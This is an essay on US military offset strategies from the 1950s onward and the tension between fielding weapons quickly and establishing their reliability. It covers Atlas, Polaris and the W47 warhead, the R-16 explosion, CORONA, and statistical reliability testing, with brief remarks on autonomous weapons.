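# Military offset strategies and the tradeoff between fielding speed and autonomy reliability

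## What offset strategies are, and why speed competes with reliability

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an opponent's military advantage, usually in numbers, by competing where one is stronger, usually in technology. The term is used mostly in American defence policy. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) describes such a strategy as a conscious attempt to balance an adversary's known advantages with "asymmetric alternatives". For example, a side with fewer tanks looks for a way to make the other side's tanks less effective instead of building more of its own.

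For an offset strategy to work, the new technology has to reach operational forces, a step militaries call fielding, and it has to perform once it is there. An offset tends to leave little time to find out whether it will.

### The three US offsets

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the United States and its NATO allies faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe. Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions, each with ten thousand or more soldiers, to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet divisions. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gave those figures in a January 2015 speech (Work, in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*). Neither the United States nor a Europe still rebuilding could afford a force of that size. Eisenhower's policy, the New Look, cut military manpower and relied on nuclear weapons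 to deter an invasion. Atlas and Polaris missiles later carried some of those weapons, and the United States put both missiles into service before it had finished testing them.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear arms, so NATO's threat to use them first had lost much of its force. The Soviet Union also had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured carriers as NATO, according to *Perry on Precision Strike* (Perry, 1997). William Perry, who ran weapons development at the US Department of Defense from 1977 to 1981, and Harold Brown, the defense secretary, funded precision weapons, stealth aircraft that radar can hardly detect, and sensors to find targets for both. Perry called the idea "no great leap of brilliance", since NATO could not enlarge its forces and better technology was the only option left.

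The third effort began in 2014 under Work and then defense secretary Chuck Hagel, and centred on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences that could keep US forces at a distance. The usual definition of an offset fits this case less well. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) notes that the aim was to solve the particular problems of fighting these two rivals, not to make up for smaller numbers. Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, does describe a numerical disadvantage, which he attributes to geography. China can mass its forces near Taiwan, while the United States has to move its own across the Pacific (Manea, 2025, *Interview with Greg Grant*).

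### Who numbered them

Nobody in Eisenhower's government called the New Look an offset. Brown did use the word, and Hasik counts 15 uses in Brown's annual report to Congress for fiscal year 1982. Brown called his policy simply the "Offset Strategy", and Perry still spoke of it in the singular in 1997. The policy had little public profile under any name. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 2016 that the approach "didn't headline speeches".

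The current numbering came largely from Work. In August 2014 he spoke to students at the National Defense University of a "first offset strategy" and a second, and called for a third (Department of Defense, *National Defense University Convocation*). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank Work had previously led, had to explain the numbering to its readers that same month. Its *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* pointed out that the 1970s effort was the one already known as the Offset Strategy. Hagel announced the new programme in November.

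Grant says Work "appropriated" the name because the Cold War effort was the last time the department had rallied against a specific adversary. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official of the period, told the RAND historians that the "myth" of the first two offsets helped give people permission to think differently.

Numbering the offsets makes their history look neater than it was. Gentile and colleagues call the terms "ahistorical", and Work's own accounts conflict. In August 2014 he said that the first offset "wasn't enduring". Five months later he said that the second had lasted for decades, "just like the first did". By 2018 he traced the idea to the Second World War, when American planners held the army to about 90 infantry divisions and counted on air power to make up the difference. The numbered version also leaves out failed attempts. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised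 its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, but critics within the Army objected that the accompanying doctrine relied on technology nobody had yet fielded. The Army had dropped the scheme by the early 1960s.

Andy Massie, a Royal Air Force officer on exchange at the Pentagon, argued in War on the Rocks' *Reframing the Third Offset as a 21st-Century Model for Deterrence* that the offsets drove escalation. He also argued that they were one part of a contest in which alliances and trade mattered more.

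The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never invaded, so nobody knows whether either of the first two offsets would have stopped it. "Thankfully, we never had our offset strategy tested," Perry said. The second offset's weapons did very well against Iraq in 1991, but the two sides were roughly equal in number. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016) calls the first offset arguably successful but adds that "one trial doesn't produce statistics". The offset labels are convenient names for three periods of investment, but that history is weak evidence that technology beats numbers.

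### Why an offset is short of time

An offset's advantage lasts until the opponent copies the technology or finds a way round it. Offsets "inevitably cause adversaries and competitors to react", Work said in an interview with Manea (2018), *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*. In response to the first offset, the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal and changed its attack plan so that successive waves of conventional forces would break through and get behind NATO's front before NATO's leaders could decide to use nuclear weapons. After watching guided weapons destroy Iraqi formations in 1991, China and Russia built missiles and targeting networks of their own.

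The shorter a lead lasts, the larger the share of it that testing uses up. Two more years of testing would use up a tenth of a lead that lasts twenty years from the day the opponent learns of it, but two fifths of one that lasts five. Work expected the third lead to be short because commercial companies were driving the technology and all competitors could get it. He predicted many "fast followers" and doubted that any single advance would give a lasting edge. Hasik also questioned whether the United States had an enduring advantage over China in AI. Ylli Bajraktari, another former aide to Work, described even shorter periods in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025). He said the war in Ukraine had shown the importance of adapting in weeks rather than years, and that the United States needed to move from "inventing" to "fielding" rapidly.

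Starting late also adds pressure to field weapons quickly. According to the thesis *Parity Avoidance*, the Pentagon begins a new offset only after its rivals have caught up, which leaves it with no advantage during the changeover. Officials in that position probably compare an untested weapon with their current force, which they think might lose, rather than with the better-tested version they could have in three years.

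An offset can be useful before it is fielded, because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. By Work's account, Soviet planners ran a war game in 1979 that assumed Assault Breaker, an American project to strike distant tank columns with guided weapons, would perform as its designers expected. The game suggested that a Soviet attack would fail, and a successful American demonstration in New Mexico in 1982 persuaded the planners that this result was right. If so, the United States gained some of the deterrent benefit years before combat showed whether such weapons worked. This could mean that there was less need to hurry, or that a good demonstration is enough, which would weaken the incentive to keep testing.

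### What reliability means, and how militaries test for it

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do when needed, under stated conditions. That probability depends on the conditions, so a missile that works nine times in ten on a dry desert range may do much worse after six months on a ship.

Assurance is a broader term, meaning the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in use. Some of that evidence comes from tests, and the rest comes from design analysis, monitoring in service, and limits on use, such as a rule that a weapon may fire only inside a marked zone.

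Militaries divide testing into two stages. In the first, developmental testing, the developer looks for faults and checks that the design meets its specification. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes this work as finding defects and "failure modes", the specific ways a system can fail, and judging when the system is ready for the next stage. When engineers find a fault, they trace the cause, change the design and test again. Reliability rises as they repeat this process (the "growth" of the title), but each repetition takes time. A programme that stops early saves that time and keeps any faults it has not yet found.

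Operational testing comes next, with ordinary troops using the system. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", and the testing office's summary, *title 10 us code*, specifies weapons for use "by typical military users". The users matter because the engineer who built a radar knows which of its alarms to ignore, and a tired operator on a night shift may not. Critics of Perry's weapons in the 1970s raised this same concern, arguing that the technology was too complex for military personnel to operate and maintain, and that it would fail in the confusion of battle. Perry thought that the 1991 war had proved them wrong, but it was reasonable to want to know before a war.

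Even a thorough operational test tries a system only in specific scenarios, as the National Academies caution, and gives limited knowledge of how the system will perform in others.

A military in a hurry can start production or deployment before development and testing are finished, which is called concurrency. This can get equipment to troops sooner and reveal faults that would not appear on a test range. But each fault then has to be fixed in every unit already delivered, which can take longer than finding it before delivery.

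### Two ways to be unreliable

A weapon can go wrong in two ways. The first is failure to function, in which the weapon does not work when wanted, as when a crew gives the launch command and the missile stays in its silo. The second is wrongful action, in which the weapon acts when or where it should not. In March 2003, for example, a properly functioning missile from a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men aboard.

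A force can compensate for weapons that fail to function by firing more of them. If each missile works with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each missile works half the time, two give a 75% chance of at least one success, four give about 94%, and seven give more than 99%. This is expensive, but armies have long done it. Before guided weapons, as Work told Manea, most munitions missed, so armies relied on huge barrages and a great deal of anti-aircraft fire to hit anything.

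By the same formula, adding weapons raises the chance that at least one will attack something it should not. If each weapon has a 1% chance of doing so on each mission, the risk is about 4% with four weapons and 63% with a hundred. Later successful interceptions do not bring back an aircrew killed by mistake. Bajraktari describes large numbers of cheap autonomous systems as a way for the United States to generate mass when it cannot match China ship for ship. Large numbers can compensate for drones that sometimes fail to arrive, but they increase the risk when drones sometimes pick the wrong target.

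| | Failure to function | Wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A missile does not launch | A battery fires on a friendly aircraft |
| Assumed rate per weapon | 50% | 1% |
| Using four weapons instead of one | Chance that none works falls from 50% to about 6% | Chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 1% to about 4% |

The arithmetic holds only if failures are independent, and often they are not. If every missile has the same faulty valve, seven may be no better than one. Copies of the same software share its mistakes, so buying more units gives less protection than the formula implies, even against failure to function.

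Wrongful action can also be reduced, though not by fielding more weapons. Commanders can require a person to approve each shot, or keep the weapon out of areas where friendly forces are. Designers can set it to fire only when its identification of the target is nearly certain. All of these measures make the weapon slower or less likely to fire, so it will miss some targets it should have engaged. A test that reports only one of the two rates can therefore make a weapon look better than it is. If every object on the range is an enemy target, the test measures how often the weapon hits, but not how often it would wrongly fire at something else.

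Autonomy makes the second kind of failure more serious. With a guided bomb, a person chooses the target and the bomb either reaches it or doesn't. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that autonomous weapons are instead "deciding munitions", because the machine chooses the target. Work expected humans to stay "in the loop", approving actions, or "on the loop", supervising them, in most cases. He made exceptions for cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence, where there may be no time to consult a human.

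### From missiles to software that learns

A military that believes it is in a race might cut tests, postpone them until after fielding, or find quicker ways to do them. It might also treat the two kinds of failure differently. The record since the 1950s is long enough to check what militaries have done.

It is harder to say whether the answer carries over to AI-enabled weapons, because their software partly learns its behaviour from data. Most of the older cases concern hardware, or programs that people wrote line by line. Engineers could replace a bad valve, but a fault in learned software may have no single part to replace. Retraining the system to remove the fault can also change how it behaves elsewhere, so earlier test results may no longer apply. On the other hand, developers can run software through thousands of simulated engagements overnight and send a correction to a whole fleet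 in a day, neither of which was possible with a rocket engine. Speed and testing may therefore compete less for these weapons than they did for missiles, at least where the simulations resemble real combat.

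## 1953 to 1962: ballistic missiles fielded before testing was finished

In 1953 the New Look depended on bombers. A bomber took hours to reach the Soviet Union, and a surprise attack could destroy it on the ground. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead more than 5,500 kilometres, would arrive in about half an hour. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that the United States could build one, and estimated that this would take six to eight years from the start of design. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009), hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific that year showed that a warhead could weigh as little as 1,500 pounds, so the missile could be smaller than planned. Another panel warned of Soviet progress, and in September 1955 Eisenhower gave the ICBM top priority.

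### How concurrency worked

The Air Force put General Bernard Schriever in charge. He reported directly to the Secretary of the Air Force and worked outside the service's normal channels, which took eight to ten years to produce a new weapon. Normally, engineers designed and tested a weapon before the service ordered it in quantity, built bases for it and trained crews. Schriever's organisation did all of this at the same time.

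According to J. S. Butz's *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (1964), each design team had a date, sometimes years away, by which its part had to be ready to go into a test missile. Launch sites, ground equipment and crews had dates too, so work on the sites went ahead before anyone knew exactly what the finished missile would look like.

This made design changes laborious. If a fuel pump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to redesign the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead, and every team working from the old drawings then had to revise its work. Managers used computers to track thousands of items and revise the schedule as changes came in.

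Under concurrency, contractors still tested each subsystem before installing it, and they fired complete missiles while holding them down on a stand. The Air Force was committing itself before it had the results, so it also paid for a second ICBM, Titan, in case the first, Atlas, failed.

The schedule also affected the design. Atlas dropped some of its engines during ascent but had only one set of fuel tanks, an arrangement known as one and a half stages. Many engineers preferred two full stages. A programme history published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1964 concluded that Atlas would probably have had them if the Air Force had not prioritised getting the missile as early as possible.

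Schriever beat the committee's estimate. The first Atlas squadron was operational little more than five years after design work started. Thor, a shorter-range missile for bases in Britain, took three and a half. Some of the time saved came from reusing other missiles' components, not from concurrency. Atlas used engines that the Air Force had already developed for Navaho, a cruise missile it later cancelled, and Thor used the engine, nose cone and guidance from Atlas. Both 1964 accounts also appeared in an anniversary issue of a magazine close to the Air Force, which had little reason to dwell on the problems caused by the haste.

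### Atlas: on alert before its crews could launch it

The first Atlas test flight failed in June 1957, and the third succeeded that December. By the spring of 1959 the Air Force was flying the Atlas D, the version it meant to put into service that autumn. Three Atlas Ds in a row exploded within three minutes of launch, according to the National Park Service's *The Atlas Missile*. Butz counts five consecutive losses, probably because he includes flights of the previous model. After the fifth loss, about six months before the missile was due in service, the Secretary of Defense called Schriever and the contractors to a meeting, but the Air Force kept the autumn date.

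An Atlas D flew successfully on 28 July. On 9 September the first operational squadron, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, launched a missile that came down within a mile of its target in the Pacific, more than 5,000 miles away. On 31 October, only three months after the run of explosions ended, three Atlas Ds with nuclear warheads went on alert at Vandenberg.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, was to operate the missiles as well. Some of its officers had doubts. "We wanted to be shown the reliability and the performance capability," General Jack Catton, a former SAC officer, said later. General Curtis LeMay supported the ICBM but pointed out that a commander could recall a bomber on its way to the target but not a missile. In the previous section's terms, Catton worried about failure to function and LeMay about wrongful action.

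Engineers from Convair, the company that built Atlas, trained the SAC crews at Vandenberg, and in September 1960 the Air Force presumed the crews were ready to take over. The first five launches under SAC's direction all failed. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*, the investigation that followed concluded that the Air Force was nowhere near ready to operate Atlas without supervision. By then, missiles had been on alert for almost a year.

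The Air Force responded with the Golden Ram programme, which ran from November 1960 to August 1961. It gave every missile unit new procedures, intensive training and simpler hardware documentation. Schriever would not end it until the crews had made five successful launches in a row, the last two without help from Convair. A fairly unreliable missile could still succeed five times in a row, but the requirement that SAC crews launch alone was important.

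In September 1960, the month when the Air Force judged its crews ready, an Atlas on a test flight travelled 9,030 miles and hit its target area off the Cape of Good Hope. A well-prepared Atlas could therefore already fly far and accurately. But the Air Force lacked evidence that its own crews could prepare and launch one, which operational testing is meant to supply. Preparing an Atlas was difficult because its steel skin was so thin that the missile would collapse without internal pressure, and crews had to raise it and fill it with liquid oxygen before launch. The failures at Vandenberg amounted to an operational test that the Air Force carried out after deployment instead of before.

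The United States had nuclear missiles on alert for 22 months before SAC crews met Schriever's standard. The missiles may still have deterred an attack, since Soviet planners could not have counted on all of them failing.

Titan, the backup missile, also had problems. In December 1960 a valve failed in the lift that lowered the missile into its silo at Vandenberg. The missile dropped five times faster than it should have, its fuel tanks burst, and the explosion wrecked the test site. The Air Force moved the tests to a training site and declared Titan operational in April 1962.

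The Air Force did make Atlas work, and all 13 squadrons were operational by the end of 1962. By 1964, each of the Air Force's ICBM types had succeeded in more than 60% of its flights. Atlas and its descendants, used mostly as space launchers, succeeded in 477 of 576 flights through 2004. But the Air Force began taking Atlas squadrons off alert in May 1964, about 17 months after the last one became operational, because crews could launch the solid-fueled Minuteman much faster. Concurrency gave the United States an early ICBM, but it also meant building bases for a design that was soon out of date. About three quarters of the Atlas project's $8 billion cost went into launch facilities. Over four years, the builders moved from open gantries to concrete shelters and then to underground silos as planners tried to protect the missiles from attack.

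### Polaris: a warhead the designers could not test

The Navy wanted a missile it could launch from a submerged submarine, which an enemy would struggle to find. Making the warhead small enough was difficult. At a conference in the summer of 1956, Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, said his laboratory could build a light one-megaton warhead within five years, although nobody had yet shown that this was possible. "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" he asked, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*.

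The first Polaris missiles were originally due to enter service in 1963, with the system reaching full capability by 1965. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Secretary of Defense moved the date for the first warheads up to October 1960. To save time, the Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and added a 133-foot section for sixteen missiles, according to the Naval Submarine League. The submarine, renamed USS George Washington, first fired a Polaris in July 1960 and left on patrol on 15 November with all sixteen missiles armed.

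The blog Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021) calls the Polaris A1 missiles "essentially prototypes". One of the main aims of the next version, the A2, was to make the missile reliable enough for a submarine's crew to maintain. The A2 entered service in mid-1962, and the Navy retired the last A1s in 1965.

The Navy had nevertheless made more than 90 Polaris test flights by early 1961, a dozen of them from submerged submarines. It could not test the missile's warhead, the W47, as often.

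A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, which a crash or fire might set off. Designers want the weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive causes no significant nuclear explosion. Livermore tested the W47 for one-point safety in 1958 and it failed, producing a nuclear yield equal to about 100 tons of TNT. Soon afterwards the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests, and the United States did not resume until September 1961.

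Livermore therefore could not develop and test a design that was safe in itself, so it added a mechanical device to prevent a nuclear explosion until the warhead armed itself in flight. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers were confident in this one, but over time corrosion made it stick. The fullest official account is *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), which three Livermore officials wrote at the request of members of Congress. It reports that inspectors found the device would not finish arming in a large number of the warheads they sampled. They inferred that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds and that the number was rising with age. Livermore replaced the faulty part of the warhead with one it knew to be one-point safe, and certified the new design with a nuclear test.

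Many accounts say that 75% of the warheads were duds. One version of the claim is that 50 to 75% would have failed, an estimate usually credited to *Nuclear weapons safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994), a study of the later Trident missile. The other is that 75% of the higher-yield model was unusable in 1966, which often appears without a source. Miller and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory that designed the warhead, give no percentage. It is safe to say that a large share of the warheads would not have worked, but 75% is the top of an unofficial range and not a measured failure rate.

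The difference matters less because either end of the range would have been serious. In early 1960, defence officials told Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. If half the warheads were duds, it could have destroyed at most 116 targets, and if three quarters were, at most 58, which is still an appalling number. A submarine with sixteen missiles would have had, on average, eight working warheads at the lower failure rate and four at the higher, before counting failures of the missiles themselves. But a submarine whose warheads were all of a similar age might have had far fewer, since corrosion would have affected them together.

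The W47 also shows that reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. Livermore added the device to prevent a wrongful action, a nuclear explosion in an accident, but the device then caused failures to function. A test had made the safety problem obvious and urgent, while the reliability problem took years to develop and nobody could have seen it when the warhead entered service.

The United States has tested a ballistic missile from launch to nuclear explosion only once. In May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris from under water, and its W47 warhead exploded as intended over the Pacific, about a thousand miles away. The test was good evidence that the system could work, but one success gave little indication of how often it would work, since a single test would have succeeded half the time even if half of all W47s were duds. Technicians had also modified the warhead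 beforehand, so it may not have matched the ones in stock.

### How much to blame on haste

The test ban contributed more to the W47's fault than the missile race did. If testing had continued, Livermore might have found a safe design and still met the 1960 date. The Navy sent the warhead to sea anyway because of the race.

Other warheads of the period had similar problems, including the W52, which was built for an Army missile. In 1959 two accidents with high explosive killed six people at the Los Alamos laboratory. The W52 used the same type of explosive, so the laboratory switched to a safer one. Its scientists checked the new design with calculations and non-nuclear experiments, and were so confident in it that they did not test the warhead immediately when the testing moratorium ended. The W52 entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the warhead produced only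 a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be of military use. The laboratory had a working redesign within three months.

According to Miller and colleagues, half of the ten new warhead designs that entered service between 1961 and 1964 developed problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Using government data, the physicist David Hafemeister found in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* (2007) that most of the defects that forced a refit in warheads since retired were design flaws. Inspectors discovered them on average less than two years after production began. This suggests that many of the flaws a longer test programme would have looked for could be found early.

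Critics had argued that the laboratories fielded weapons without testing them thoroughly. Miller and two other officials replied that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested. Laboratories usually made fewer than ten nuclear tests of a design in total, and in each case their experts had thought the weapon reliable when it entered service. The three officials wrote their report to persuade Congress not to restrict nuclear testing. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, reviewed the same problems for the same members of Congress in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) and concluded that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified. His conclusion was about the warheads of 1987, so it does not change what happened to the W47. Both sides accepted that weapons had gone into service with serious faults.

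The Navy was more cautious with its next missile, the Polaris A3. It had planned to use a single one-megaton warhead, but nobody had tested one of the right size and weight before the moratorium. It instead put three smaller warheads on each missile, using a design already tested at 200 kilotons. The A3 went to sea in 1964. Even in a race, the Navy did not always accept an untested part, at least when a tested one could do the job.

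### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union was also in a hurry. Its first ICBM, the R-7, had flown in 1957 and launched Sputnik, but it was a poor weapon because it needed a huge launch pad and hours of preparation. The engineer Mikhail Yangel was developing a replacement, the R-16, with propellants that could stay in the missile's tanks for days. These propellants were also highly toxic and ignited on contact with each other.

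Yangel's team prepared the first R-16 for launch at the Baikonur range in Kazakhstan in October 1960. The Soviet leadership wanted a success before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution. After fuelling the missile, the crew found leaks and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks and remove the missile for repair, which would have taken weeks. The commission in charge decided to repair it on the pad with its tanks full. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, sat on a chair close to the missile during the work, and many people with no task there stayed nearby.

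On the evening of 24 October, about half an hour before the planned launch, technicians were resetting a switch that controlled the order of events in flight. Earlier preparations had removed the safeguards that should have blocked a stray command. The second-stage engine started and burned through the first-stage tanks. The fire killed Nedelin and many of the engineers and soldiers on the pad. Estimates of the death toll range from about 74 to more than 120. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and Soviet readers did not learn the truth until 1989.

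This was a wrongful action in a test, and the deadline contributed directly to it. The crew knew about the faults, and the commission chose a dangerous way of fixing them because it was quicker. Concurrency in the American programmes mostly put money and readiness at risk, but at Baikonur the officials also abandoned the ordinary safety rules that protect people looking for faults. It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the race with the United States and how much from the wish to mark an anniversary.

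The disaster delayed the R-16 by only a few months. It flew in February 1961, and the first units went on alert late that year.

### The missile gap

Americans knew nothing of this in 1960. They had seen Sputnik and heard the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that a "missile gap" would soon leave the United States far behind. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961.

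Eisenhower doubted the more alarming predictions. U-2 spy plane flights had found no sign of large-scale deployment, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and they stopped after a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. Satellites then photographed much of the remaining territory. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number of operational R-7 launchers at four, which means the missile gap was in America's favour.

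| | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US estimate of February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| US estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Usual figure today | About 4 |

In hindsight, the United States could have spent another year or two on Atlas and Polaris at little risk. SAC could have completed something like Golden Ram before putting the missiles on alert, and the Navy could have waited for a better warhead. Officials in 1958 did not know this, and they would have been blamed for waiting if the estimates of Soviet missiles had turned out to be right. But they also had reason to seek a better count of those missiles, which would have shown how much time they had for testing and cost far less than a missile force.

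Khrushchev boasted to deter the United States by making a small missile force look large, and for a time this worked. But his boasts also helped persuade Congress and two presidents to build a large American force quickly, which left the Soviet Union further behind than before.

### CORONA and the case for flying, failing and fixing

The satellites came from CORONA, a secret CIA and Air Force programme that the government presented to the public as a scientific project called Discoverer. A Thor missile with an added upper stage put each satellite into orbit. The camera used film, and a capsule brought the film back through the atmosphere for an aircraft to catch or a ship to pick up.

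Flights began in February 1959, and the first twelve Discoverers all failed to return a capsule. Some did not reach orbit. On others the acetate film became brittle in the vacuum and snapped, so engineers changed to a polyester base. One capsule came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen and was never recovered. Small rockets were supposed to steady the capsule by spinning it, but they exploded, and engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas. On 11 August 1960 the programme recovered its first capsule, from Discoverer 13, which carried instruments but no camera. A week later Discoverer 14 returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

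CORONA is probably the best evidence from this period that flying a system often and quickly fixing its faults can make it reliable. Many of its failures depended on the combined effects of vacuum, cold and re-entry, which no laboratory of the time could fully reproduce. Flying about once a month exposed the faults faster than further study on the ground would have. Thor, its launcher, improved in a similar way. Schriever told Congress in July 1961 that after its early troubles Thor had succeeded in 23 of 26 attempts. By April 1964 the Air Force claimed only nine failures in 140 launches, probably counting only space launches, since the hundredth Thor of any kind had already flown in October 1960.

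Several things made this possible. Engineers learned of each failure quickly, and radio signals from the satellite often helped them find the cause. Another satellite was usually ready within weeks, so they could soon test a repair. A failed flight cost money and delayed the programme but put nobody in danger. Eisenhower also kept supporting the programme through a year and a half of failures, which is unusual for an expensive project.

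Atlas met some of these conditions, because its failures were obvious and the Air Force could keep launching until it had fixed the problems with the missile and then those with the crews. The W47 warhead met hardly any of them, because it sat unused in a submarine for months, its fault developed slowly, and for nearly three years the designers could not test one by detonating it. The Navy learned nothing from deploying more of the warheads until inspectors began taking samples apart.

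CORONA also had an easier standard to meet than a missile force. It kept losing many satellites after August 1960 but was still very valuable, because one good roll of film could change the estimate of Soviet strength, and a failed flight only meant waiting for the next one. A missile force has to work the moment a war starts, with no time to find the fault and try again.

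## 1957 to 1964: how many tests show that a weapon works

When the Air Force put its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, it had little idea how often they would work. The Pentagon was already adopting statistical methods that could have provided an estimate, because its electronic equipment kept breaking down.

### Vacuum tubes and the AGREE report

Military electronics of the 1940s and 1950s ran on vacuum tubes, which did the job transistors do now and often burned out. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook for the Air Force, reports that about 70% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly in 1949. Radar sets were malfunctioning 84% of the time. The Navy had to keep nine tubes in its supply line for every one in use.

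Missiles had the same problem, but worse, because the failure of almost any part could bring one down. If a missile needs all of its *n* parts, and each works independently with probability *r*, the whole missile works with probability *r*^*n*. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) calculated this for parts that are each 99% reliable. A missile with 50 of them works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 works about 5% of the time. Flight tests were also a poor way to find the bad part, because they usually destroyed the missile. After World War II, the United States fired 68 captured German V-2 rockets. Of these, 36 failed, and engineers established the cause of only six failures.

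In December 1950 the Pentagon set up a temporary group to study the problem. The group recommended that the services set numerical reliability requirements and test new designs thoroughly in the laboratory and the field before authorising full production. The second recommendation was nearly the opposite of concurrency, which the Air Force chose for Atlas a few years later. Henney and his co-editors anticipated this conflict. They wrote that reliability would slow technical progress and that the cost "remains to be assessed, but it is real".

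A permanent body, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), followed in August 1952. Schilling and Neubauer's *Reliability Sampling* quotes its 1957 report, which defined reliability as "the probability of performing without failure a specified function under given conditions" for a specified time. With this definition, a buyer could specify reliability as a number. A contract could require a radar to run for an average of 100 hours between failures, and the maker would have to demonstrate this before the service accepted it.

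In such a test, the maker runs several sets, repairs any that fail and continues. The total running time divided by the number of failures gives the mean time between failures. AGREE recommended sequential tests, in which the tester uses the results so far to decide whether to accept the equipment, reject it or keep testing, with a cut-off to limit the test's length. The tester can therefore decide quickly when equipment is very good or very bad. Each plan balances the buyer's risk of accepting bad equipment against the maker's risk of having good equipment rejected. *The Exact Analysis of Sequential Life Tests* (1963) later showed how to compute the properties of AGREE's plans exactly.

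These plans assume that equipment fails at a constant rate, however old it is. If the mean time between failures is *m*, the chance of running for a time *t* without a failure is e^(−*t*/*m*). The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from the electronics on its bombers. If 20 hours was the mean, a ten-hour mission had about a 61% chance of finishing without an electronics failure.

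A constant failure rate also lets the tester save time by running more radars at once. Ten radars running for 23 hours provide as much evidence as one running for 230. But Henney and colleagues noted that tubes were most likely to fail in their first 50 or 100 hours, and that some eventually wore out. A 23-hour test of new radars would catch many of the early failures and none of the late ones, so it could underestimate or overestimate their reliability.

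The electronics company RCA (1969) claimed to have run the first demonstration test under AGREE. By 1964 reliability engineering had grown from the study of tube failures into its own discipline, and Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Management Handbook* (1964) gave most of the credit to the military's insistence that contractors practise it. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* treats the AGREE report as one of the field's foundations.

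Militaries sometimes buy weapons that miss their numerical requirements. Between 2006 and 2011, the Pentagon's independent testing office reported on 52 major systems. Half fell short of their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production. Cherry, Easterling and colleagues (2015) say in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* that a perceived urgency to deploy new technology often leads to such decisions.

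### What ten firings can show

A radar can run for hundreds of hours, but each missile firing uses up a missile and yields one result, a success or a failure. In February 1960, when the first Atlas missiles had been on alert for less than four months, Lieutenant Colonel J. W. Anderson of Strategic Air Command told a symposium on missile reliability what this meant for a nuclear force.

In *What Reliability Means to SAC*, Anderson (1960) counted a missile as a success only if it launched once the crew pressed the button and its warhead exploded on the target with its full yield.

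Suppose five of ten missiles succeed. The measured reliability is 50%, but a better or worse missile could easily have given the same result. The lower limit of the plausible range is the reliability at which five or more successes would happen only 10% of the time, which is about 27%. The upper limit, at which five or fewer would happen only 10% of the time, is about 73%. With 10% left out at each end, this is an 80% confidence range. A 95% confidence range is wider, from 19% to 81%.

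Anderson described a confidence level as "a probability of a probability". Strictly, it is a property of the method used to estimate the missile's reliability. If SAC repeated the ten firings many times and calculated a new range each time, at least 80% of those ranges would contain the true reliability.

Ten successes in twenty firings put a weapon's true success rate between 34% and 66%, at 80% confidence. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many firings.

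### More missiles or better ones

SAC cared about this because reliability determined how many missiles it needed. Anderson imagined that SAC wanted a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and assumed that any warhead that arrived would destroy its target. If each missile works 80% of the time, two aimed at the same target have a 96% chance of destroying it, so 400 missiles are enough. If each works 40% of the time, five give only a 92% chance and six give just over 95%, so SAC needs 1,200 missiles, three times as many.

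The 95% applies to each target separately. With 400 missiles at 80% reliability, SAC could expect to destroy 192 of the 200 targets, but its chance of destroying all 200 would be about 1 in 3,500.

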